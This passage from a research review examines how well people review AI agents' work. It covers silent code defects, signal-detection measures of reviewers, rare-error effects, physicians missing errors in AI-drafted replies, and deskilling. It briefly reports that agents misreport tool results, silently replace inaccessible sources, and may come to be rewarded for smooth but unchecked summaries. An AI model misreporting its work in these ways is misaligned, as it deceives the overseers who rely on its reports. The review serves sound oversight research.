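O'Brien and colleagues found a similar gap in the accounts of everyday use they collected. Researchers' confidence in their ability to evaluate the tool's output was not reliably related to which checks they reported, or how many. It correlated with their confidence in the tool and their confidence that they could have done the task alone, at about 0.3 for each. Nobody knew whether the code was right, so the accounts show only that confidence can be unrelated to the checking people report.

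The ratings of thoroughness were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. A reviewer who feels less thorough than usual may therefore have a good reason to look again. But participants who generally rated themselves higher were not reliably doing more, so a manager could not use the ratings to decide which of two reviewers to trust. Even the comparison within one person is limited, because participants gave the ratings after the task, and finding a defect could itself make them feel that they had been thorough.

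### Time on task

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. The experiment can't show whether another five minutes would have helped them catch the defects they missed.

The main difficulty is that finding a defect creates more work. Suppose two participants each spend six minutes checking the billing function. One notices the missing refunds in the last minute and spends another five minutes rewriting and retesting the code. The other notices nothing and submits it. Their total times are 11 and six minutes, but they spent the same time checking, and the extra five minutes were a result of finding the defect.

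Another possible explanation is that participants who took the study more seriously both worked longer and chose better tests. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the link between time and success held after they adjusted for the round, the position of the task and repeated measurements of the same person, but such adjustments cannot establish which came first. Differences between the tasks are also evidence against a simple rule that more time means more detection. The billing task had the shortest average time and the highest success rate, while people spent two and a half minutes longer on the timetable and almost always missed its defect. To find out how time affects detection, researchers would have to randomly assign some people more time, or at least measure the time until each person recognized the defect.

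Other measures of effort were also hard to interpret. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time on resolved defects and 43% on missed ones, but they may have been reading and thinking or just waiting for the agent. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish the same person's successes from their failures. Qiao and colleagues caution that the time their developers spent viewing code doesn't show why they opened a file or whether they understood it. The same caution applies to the extra seconds that Khojah and colleagues' reviewers spent on code with an AI label.

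### Who improved, and when

Success rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. People did some extra checking in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, so more frequent checking doesn't explain the rise. The share of cases with relevant checking rose from 50% to 63%, with revealing evidence from 42% to 57%, and with recognition of the error from 31% to 54%. Once the researchers accounted for differences between the tasks, only the improvements in recognition and resolution were statistically clear. The increases in relevant checking and revealing evidence suggest that people also chose better tests, but they could be due to chance.

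Practice with the interface may explain part of the rise, and the results that participants saw between rounds may explain another part. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks, learned that one had failed, and began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Reviewers at work rarely get this kind of feedback, because nothing later reveals the silent defects they miss. If nobody tells the accounts manager about last month's credit note, the manager has no reason to check this month's folder differently.

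More skilled programmers also resolved more of their silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not linked to better results, and less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. One participant, who had accepted the code after running the tests, admitted to understanding the expected output but not all of the code.

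A visible failure may put people on their guard briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. However, the 11 cases come from just six people, and for them the silent defect was always the last task of the round, so tiredness could have played a part. The counts also seem to be one short. The paper reports that participants resolved 40% of all silent defects that followed a visible failure in the same round, which would be 14 of 35, but 12 and one make 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's result would be two of 11.

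In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, failures of the automated aid affected people more strongly than a period of reliable operation did, which gives some reason to doubt that a single success could undo the effect of a failure so quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues call their own result suggestive. Even when a failure does make people more suspicious of the next output, they can end up rejecting good work along with bad unless they also get better at telling the two apart.

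## Telling wrong work from right, and being ready to reject it

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling wrong work from right, or by rejecting more work overall. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study the senses, measures the ability to tell them apart separately from the readiness to reject. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying the theory to people who oversee AI.

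### Hits and false alarms

Every review ends in one of four ways. If the output is wrong, rejecting it is a hit and accepting it is a miss. If the output is right, rejecting it is a false alarm. Textbooks confusingly call accepting it a "correct rejection", because the reviewer has rejected the idea that something is wrong. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs they reject.

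A reviewer could catch 90% of an agent's errors by rejecting nine outputs in ten without reading them. In a batch of 1,000 outputs of which 20 are wrong, this would catch about 18 errors but also reject about 882 good outputs. A second reviewer with the same hit rate and a false alarm rate of 10% would also catch about 18 errors, but would reject only about 98 good outputs.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make a similar complaint about research on vigilance, in which people watch for rare events over long periods. When people's detection rate falls, they may have become worse at noticing the event, or they may have started to demand more evidence before reporting it. The false alarm rate helps to tell these apart, since it rises when people get worse at noticing and falls when they demand more evidence.

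The same problem arises in measuring how good a reviewer is. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point out that a test that counts only the errors caught rewards reviewers for being suspicious. In the commercial test they are developing, candidates have to correct the errors in an AI's draft and leave its correct content alone, including some that looks surprising. Similarly, the most demanding standard of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) requires people to step in on errors and to trust the AI when it is working well.

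### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some evidence of a problem. Wrong outputs give more on average, but the amount varies, so a right output can look wrong and vice versa. On a graph, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. The reviewer rejects any output whose evidence exceeds a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the curves. A reviewer with a positive c needs more evidence than that before rejecting, and so leans towards accepting. A reviewer with a negative c leans towards rejecting. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false alarm rate, the formulas are:

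d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas follow from placing the centre of the curve for right outputs at 0, the centre of the curve for wrong outputs at d′, and the threshold at k. FA is the share of the first curve above k, so z(FA) = −k. H is the share of the second curve above k, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(FA) from z(H) gives d′. Adding them, halving the sum and reversing the sign gives k − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two centres.

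The reviewer who rejects 90% of all work at random has a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.28. The reviewer with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0.

A reviewer's sensitivity depends on what they look at as well as on their skill. In the accounts manager's spreadsheet, the row for the credit note looks exactly like a charge, so for this mistake the two curves coincide and d′ is zero. A more suspicious manager who still looked only at the spreadsheet would query more rows, both correct and incorrect. Opening the documents moves the curves apart if the manager can recognise a credit note.

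*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that the criterion can shift while overall accuracy hardly changes. In the experiment, 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to report the theme. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. The criterion here measures readiness to report a theme, not readiness to reject the AI's advice, so the result doesn't show which way a reviewer of agents' work would shift.

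### How well programmers judged AI-written assertions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured both rates for assertions written by AI. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that people could read much less by reviewing a few assertions instead of a whole program, but this works only if people can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one.

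All 86 participants knew Python, and two-thirds were professional developers. Each judged whether AI-written assertions about ten short functions, one per function, were correct, assuming the functions themselves were correct. Half of the assertions were incorrect, meaning they would raise an error for at least one correct result.

One function, for example, returns the items that two lists have in common, listing each item once. The incorrect assertion gives the wrong result when an item appears twice in the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two 1s. Only 10% of the people who judged this assertion recognised it as incorrect.

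Overall, participants accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion and was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. People who missed silent defects in the agent's code were similarly confident.

Participants took 123 seconds on average to recognise an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. They had nothing to repair in this study, so repairs can't explain the extra time. But the difference doesn't show that looking for longer leads to detection, because some of the extra time may come after detection. In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud while judging assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they thought an assertion was incorrect, they worked through an example that would make it fail, and in 14 of those 18 they did so to confirm a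 suspicion they already had.

Most of the assertions came with an explanation in plain English, but the explanations made no significant difference to accuracy overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people were right 54% of the time, less often than with an exact explanation. These incomplete explanations also raised confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 with no explanation. People with no explanation were right 63% of the time, but the difference from 54% could be chance.

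For signal detection theory, the incorrect assertions are the errors to catch. The hit rate is therefore 0.49, and the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.74, or 0.26. As z(0.49) is about −0.025 and z(0.26) is about −0.643:

d′ = −0.025 + 0.643 ≈ 0.62

c = −½(−0.025 − 0.643) ≈ 0.33

The positive c means that participants leaned towards accepting. Because half of the assertions were incorrect and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best threshold was the midpoint, but moving it there would hardly have raised their accuracy. With a d′ of 0.62 and a c of 0, they would have been right about 62% of the time on both kinds of assertion, and their actual average was 61.5%. Their lean towards accepting explains why they judged correct assertions more accurately (74%) than incorrect ones (49%), but they made so many mistakes overall because their sensitivity was low.

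On two of the functions, participants could barely tell the correct assertion from the incorrect one, and only their readiness to reject differed. On the function about common items, they judged the correct assertion accurately 92% of the time and the incorrect one 10% of the time, because they accepted each about nine times in ten. On the function about matching brackets, they rejected each 82% of the time. Each of these rates comes from only a dozen or so judgements.

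Rates pooled over many people and tasks only approximate what any one person can do. For example, two reviewers could each have a d′ of 2, one reluctant to reject, with 50% hits and 2% false alarms, and the other quick to reject, with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Their pooled rates would be 74% hits and 26% false alarms, which give a d′ of only about 1.3. The programmers may likewise have been somewhat better individually than their pooled d′ of 0.62.

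### The same rates when few outputs are wrong

Half of the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, but most of an agent's outputs may well be right. Suppose a reviewer with the programmers' pooled rates checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. The reviewer catches about 10 of the errors (0.49 × 20) and misses the rest, but also rejects about 255 correct outputs (0.26 × 980). Only about one in 27 of the 265 rejected outputs is wrong. The error rate among the accepted outputs is about 1.4%, down from 2% before review.

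The table compares this reviewer with one who has the same sensitivity but is much more suspicious, and with one who has the same criterion but is much better at telling wrong work from right.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct outputs rejected, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programmers' pooled rates | 49% | 26% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 10 | 255 |
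| More suspicious | 90% | 75% | 0.62 | −0.97 | 18 | about 730 |
| More sensitive | 75% | 9% | 2.00 | 0.33 | 15 | about 90 |

The suspicious reviewer catches eight more errors than the first but also rejects about 475 more correct outputs. The more sensitive reviewer catches five more and rejects far fewer correct ones. A manager who tells reviewers to be more careful may get either change, and can't tell which from the number of errors caught.

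How ready a reviewer should be to reject depends on the base rate, which is the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold. The reviewer should reject an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. Here β is the number of right outputs per wrong one, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to the harm of a miss.

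In the batch of 1,000, there are 49 right outputs for each wrong one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 49, and a reviewer with a d′ of 0.62 will almost never see evidence that strong. It is then best to accept everything, which leads to 20 mistakes, while reviewing leads to 265 (10 misses and 255 false alarms). Reviewing is better only if a miss is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm, because the reviewer rejects about 26 correct outputs for every error caught.

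That ratio is plausible, because rejecting an output often leads only to a second look, while missing an error can make the company pay 2,400 euros it doesn't owe. But if each second look takes ten minutes, the reviewer spends over four hours on correct outputs for every error found.

### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

The calculation so far assumes that a reviewer's hit rate stays the same when errors become rare. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items, suggests that the hit rate may fall. Psychologists call this drop the prevalence effect.

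Radiologists first raised the concern because they look for rare things. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues were the first researchers in visual cognition to explore the question, and they found that people missed targets much more often when the targets were rare. WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011) quotes Wolfe's summary: "If you don't find it often, you often don't find it." Later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners too.

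The effect of rarity on detection can be large. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players had to spot 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Most of the effect seems to come from the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which targets appeared on 1–30% of trials and searches in which they appeared on about half. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a difference of 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift in criterion may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report larger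 shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished.

People may also stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and asked after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. A lower threshold does little to help a reviewer who isn't concentrating, so the two explanations call for different responses.

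### A field experiment on labelling rare cells

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined the effect in the kind of paid work that companies use to train AI systems. They first reanalysed laboratory data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. When only 10% of the images were blasts, the students missed 51% of the blasts on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because most judgements of blast images were wrong and a majority vote amplifies the more common judgement.

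The field experiment involved 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two-thirds of the images each person saw represented the real work. These came without feedback, and 20% of them were blasts in every group. The other third had known answers, and the app told users whether they had got these right and ranked users on the results. Epping and colleagues varied the share of blasts among the images with feedback (20% or 50%) and the form of the answer (yes or no, or a probability), which made four groups of about 70 people each.

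When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, people missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the real work and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the other cells. The midpoints of those ranges give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.4. When half of the feedback images were blasts, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of error were much closer to even. The real work was the same in both cases, so people must have approached it differently. However, people in the second case also saw more blasts overall, 30% of all images instead of 20%, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more blasts.

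The probability answers suggest that people had much of the information they needed but gave estimates that were too low. Combining nine yes-or-no answers for each image still missed 28% of blasts when blasts were rare in the feedback. Epping and colleagues then used the images with known answers to correct the probability answers statistically, first for each person and then for the group. In one example, after the first step, about three-quarters of the images that the group gave a 29–43% chance of being a blast were blasts. Correcting the group's estimates upwards cut the miss rate to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%. Planting errors in reviews also relies on mixing known cases into a reviewer's work.

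### What happens as agents become more reliable

If the same thing happens when people review agents' work, they may miss a larger share of the errors when an agent is more reliable. This could happen even with a perfectly rational reviewer. For example, suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2, a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the reviewer always sets the threshold according to the formula for β. This reviewer catches 92% of the errors when the agent gets 10% of its outputs wrong, but only 58% when the agent gets 1% wrong, even though the errors are no more subtle and the reviewer is just as able.

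Out of 1,000 outputs, about 8 errors get past the reviewer in the first case and about 4 in the second. The better agent is still safer, but although it makes 90% fewer errors, the number that reach the user falls by only about half. False alarms drop from about 250 to about 36, so the shift is reasonable if the reviewer has correctly judged how much harm misses and false alarms do. It becomes a mistake if a miss does more harm than the reviewer thinks, or if the reviewer underestimates how often the agent is wrong. Reviewers can easily underestimate this because the errors they miss count as successes in the agent's record.

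This consequence is still largely inferred from other tasks. No published experiment seems to vary how often an agent is wrong and measure how many of its errors reviewers catch. Half of the assertions that Kaufman and colleagues used were incorrect, and two-thirds of the functions in the silent-defect experiment had some kind of fault, so neither setting resembles work in which errors are rare.

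One reason for doubt is that reviewers of agents' work seldom learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got this feedback after every trial. In some tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start to count milder cases as targets when clear ones become rare, so a reviewer of a very good agent might object to trivial matters. On the other hand, the students who missed half of the blasts also got no feedback during the main part of the experiment, though the researchers had told them how common blasts would be. Many people who use an agent similarly have some idea of how reliable it is.

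Reviewing an agent's work also differs from searching an image. Someone searching an image knows what the target looks like and usually decides within seconds, while a reviewer may take several minutes, can run tests, and often doesn't know what kind of mistake to look for. A direct experiment would also take a lot of time. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time, researchers need about 5,000 reviews to observe what people do with 50 errors, which is 500 hours of reviewing at six minutes each.

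## What a reviewer needs to know

Reviewers use three kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of the subject. Opening document 217 helps the accounts manager only if the manager knows what a credit note is. The second is knowledge of the particular case. A doctor checking a drafted prescription can judge from general medical knowledge whether the dose would be safe, but needs to know the patient's history to judge whether this patient has reacted badly to the drug before. The third is knowledge of how AI systems tend to fail, which helps if an AI wrote the draft.

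### Three kinds of knowledge

Reviewing the invoice job requires some knowledge of bookkeeping. A reviewer who doesn't know that a credit note reduces a debt could see that the figure 1,200 on the page matches the one in the spreadsheet and approve the row.

Reviewers can find other errors if they know the case. Suppose another supplier delivers eight pallets but bills the company for ten. The agent copies the invoice correctly, and the order was also for ten, so even an excellent bookkeeper from outside the company would find nothing wrong. Someone who was in the warehouse that day would immediately object that only eight arrived.

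*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives a medical example, in which an AI summary of a simulated patient record mentioned a decision to increase diabetes medication "due to worsening control". That is a common reason for raising a dose, so the sentence looks fine to anyone who knows about diabetes. The full record showed that the dose went up because the patient had tolerated 500 mg of metformin, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control had worsened.

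A reviewer who knows how agents fail knows where to look. Mitchell and colleagues list some typical failures: agents call a real tool with the wrong settings, misreport what it returned, or silently replace a source they can't access. In the invoice job, one scan might be too blurred to read, and the agent might fill in the amount from the order instead. A reviewer who knew about this failure would start with the blurriest scans. Bookkeeping alone would give no reason to pick that row, because its amount would match the order.

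There is less evidence on how much this third kind of knowledge helps. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Afterwards, 93% of those told about possible errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. But a warning may also make people more willing to say they saw errors, and the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not reliably differ. A general warning also gives a reviewer much less information than a specific one about blurred scans.

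*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use AI to draft documents, found that those who had come across AI errors checked the drafts more completely, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. The causation could run either way, since people who check more will also find more errors.

Sometimes only the requester knows what counts as correct. The accounts manager may want disputed invoices left out of the total until they are resolved, but may never have written this down. An outside accountant could then check all 400 rows and approve a total that the manager can't use.

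The requester, though, often does not know the subject well, which may be why they asked an agent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that even experts rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. The knowledge needed to review one piece of work may therefore be spread over several people.

### Physicians checking drafted replies

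Reviewers who have the relevant knowledge don't always use it. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* summarise the study.

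Four of the drafts contained errors. One misnamed a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

For each error, epocrates reports, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it adequately, and 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four, and only five caught the ketoacidosis.

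The two ranges also show that editing a draft is poor evidence of having checked it. Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four more edited it but left the error in.

All four errors involve everyday primary care, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the misses. The results don't show how much the drafts contributed, because the physicians had a draft for every message. We can't tell how many would have overlooked the child's symptoms when writing their own reply.

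The drafts on the blood clot and the ketoacidosis were probably dangerous partly because of what they left out. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, also finds omissions particularly hard to spot. A reply about stomach bugs can read well and still be wrong. To see the error, the physician has to go back to the parent's message and diagnose the child from it, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

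The same review reports a much better result for notes produced by speech recognition, where human reviewers cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a misheard word often looks odd on the page.

In Biro's simulation, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This would fit the research on rare targets, but they did not vary how many drafts were wrong, so they did not test this explanation.

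In practice, physicians may send fewer drafts unread. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers three trials in live record systems in which clinicians used only 12% to 20% of the drafts overall. In one of these trials, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Errors are probably also rarer than four in 18. In another study in the review, cancer specialists judged that about 7% of AI drafts risked severe harm or death. But clinicians presumably choose the drafts that look right, and the ketoacidosis draft looked right to 15 physicians.

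### How far experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experienced reviewers' knowledge of the subject keeps them from following wrong advice. In the study, done before most doctors had access to chatbots, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a grade presented as an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

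*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). They read every scan both with and without an AI's markings. The last two columns of the table cover scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Brain scans rated clear, false AI finding |
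|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience clearly helped in both experiments. The three groups of radiologists graded mammograms about equally well when the suggestions were correct, but their accuracy differed when the suggestions were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

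Every image in the mammography experiment had an AI suggestion, so part of the gap between 82.3% and 45.5% could come from correct suggestions improving the other grades. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no real consequences. The aneurysm experiment includes readings done without AI for comparison, but each of its percentages comes from only 30 readings. The very experienced readers could also check the AI's suggestions fairly easily, because the AI had marked the exact place to look.

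Experience may protect less when the AI overlooks something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten professional breast-screening readers in the UK found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they read without AI, but only 39% when they read with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result makes sense because readers can inspect a false mark if they doubt it, but have no mark to direct them to a cancer the AI missed.

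People show the same weakness when they think the advice comes from a human. Sánchez also cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases.

### Trials with language models

More recent trials have used written cases and language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

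The physicians offered flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered unaltered ones. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the recommendations were flawed, so if the other cases were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial shows that AI errors could still mislead these physicians after a general course on such errors. Sánchez notes that there was no untrained group, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

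In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found both a benefit and a drawback. They built CORA, an AI assistant that searches medical texts and cites passages for its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

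The assistance raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The 48 cases in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong are more useful for understanding review. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

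Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Judging whether it does takes knowledge of the subject, and these physicians had plenty. But the numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the passages. Physicians who were already wavering may simply have been more inclined to see support for the other answer.

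People with less expertise often gain more from AI advice and are also worse at rejecting it when it is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, more skilled programmers also found more of the silent defects. Expertise therefore gives reviewers some protection, but a company would be unwise to treat an expert's approval as proof that the work is correct.

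Review is also difficult when the AI knows the subject better than the reviewer. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians failed to benefit. Sánchez hypothesizes that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so physicians can't readily tell when the AI's diagnosis is better than their own. By contrast, anyone trained to read a scan can check a marked spot by looking at it.

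Current models are considerably stronger than GPT-4. As agents come to know more about bookkeeping or medicine than their reviewers do, a reviewer's main advantage may increasingly be knowing facts about the situation that the agent doesn't, such as that only eight pallets arrived or that the manager wants disputed invoices left out.

### Whether reviewing erodes the skill it needs

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that as a machine takes over more of a job, its human operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. Better automation can therefore leave operators less prepared to step in when the machine fails, often in rare and difficult situations that call for more skill than the routine work did. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents.

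Mitchell and colleagues sum up their version as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that this could also make the agents worse, because developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, developers may end up rewarding agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

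The slogan conflates the claim that people lose a skill when they stop practising it with the claim that reviewing causes the loss. An accounts manager who hasn't reconciled an invoice in three years will probably be rusty whether they spent that time approving an agent's spreadsheets or running the sales department. Reviewing might even slow the decline if it involves opening some of the documents. To show that reviewing itself causes the loss, a study would have to compare reviewers with people who had stopped doing the task and didn't review it either.

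Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite about current AI tools is also indirect. It includes programmers' reports of losing focus and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, neither of which shows that anyone became worse at finding errors.

The most direct measurements come from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

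That is a large drop for three months, in something that matters to patients. But neither the doctors nor the patients were randomly assigned, and a change in the kind of patients examined without AI could explain part of it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's change from the first phase to the last was statistically significant. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better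 and two stayed about the same.

The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors may have lost the habit of looking carefully more than the ability to recognise adenomas. The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a modest lasting loss, though. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the final phase, and the study counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so any decline in finding smaller ones would not show up.

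Colonoscopy is also only lightly automated, because the doctor still performs the whole examination and watches the screen throughout. Someone who only approves an agent's finished work may practise far less, so their risk of losing skill could be greater than either study suggests.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that beginners may never acquire the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence against this. In this small retrospective study of six doctors, those who had trained with AI performed better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. But those trainees were doing colonoscopies all along, whereas a junior bookkeeper who has only ever approved an agent's spreadsheets may never have had to work out what to do with a credit note.

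## What the reviewer is shown

Reviewers can use their knowledge to catch an error only if the screen shows the relevant details. Someone who knows the price of a child's ticket to the Seattle Aquarium can't correct an agent's figure for it if the agent reports only a total.

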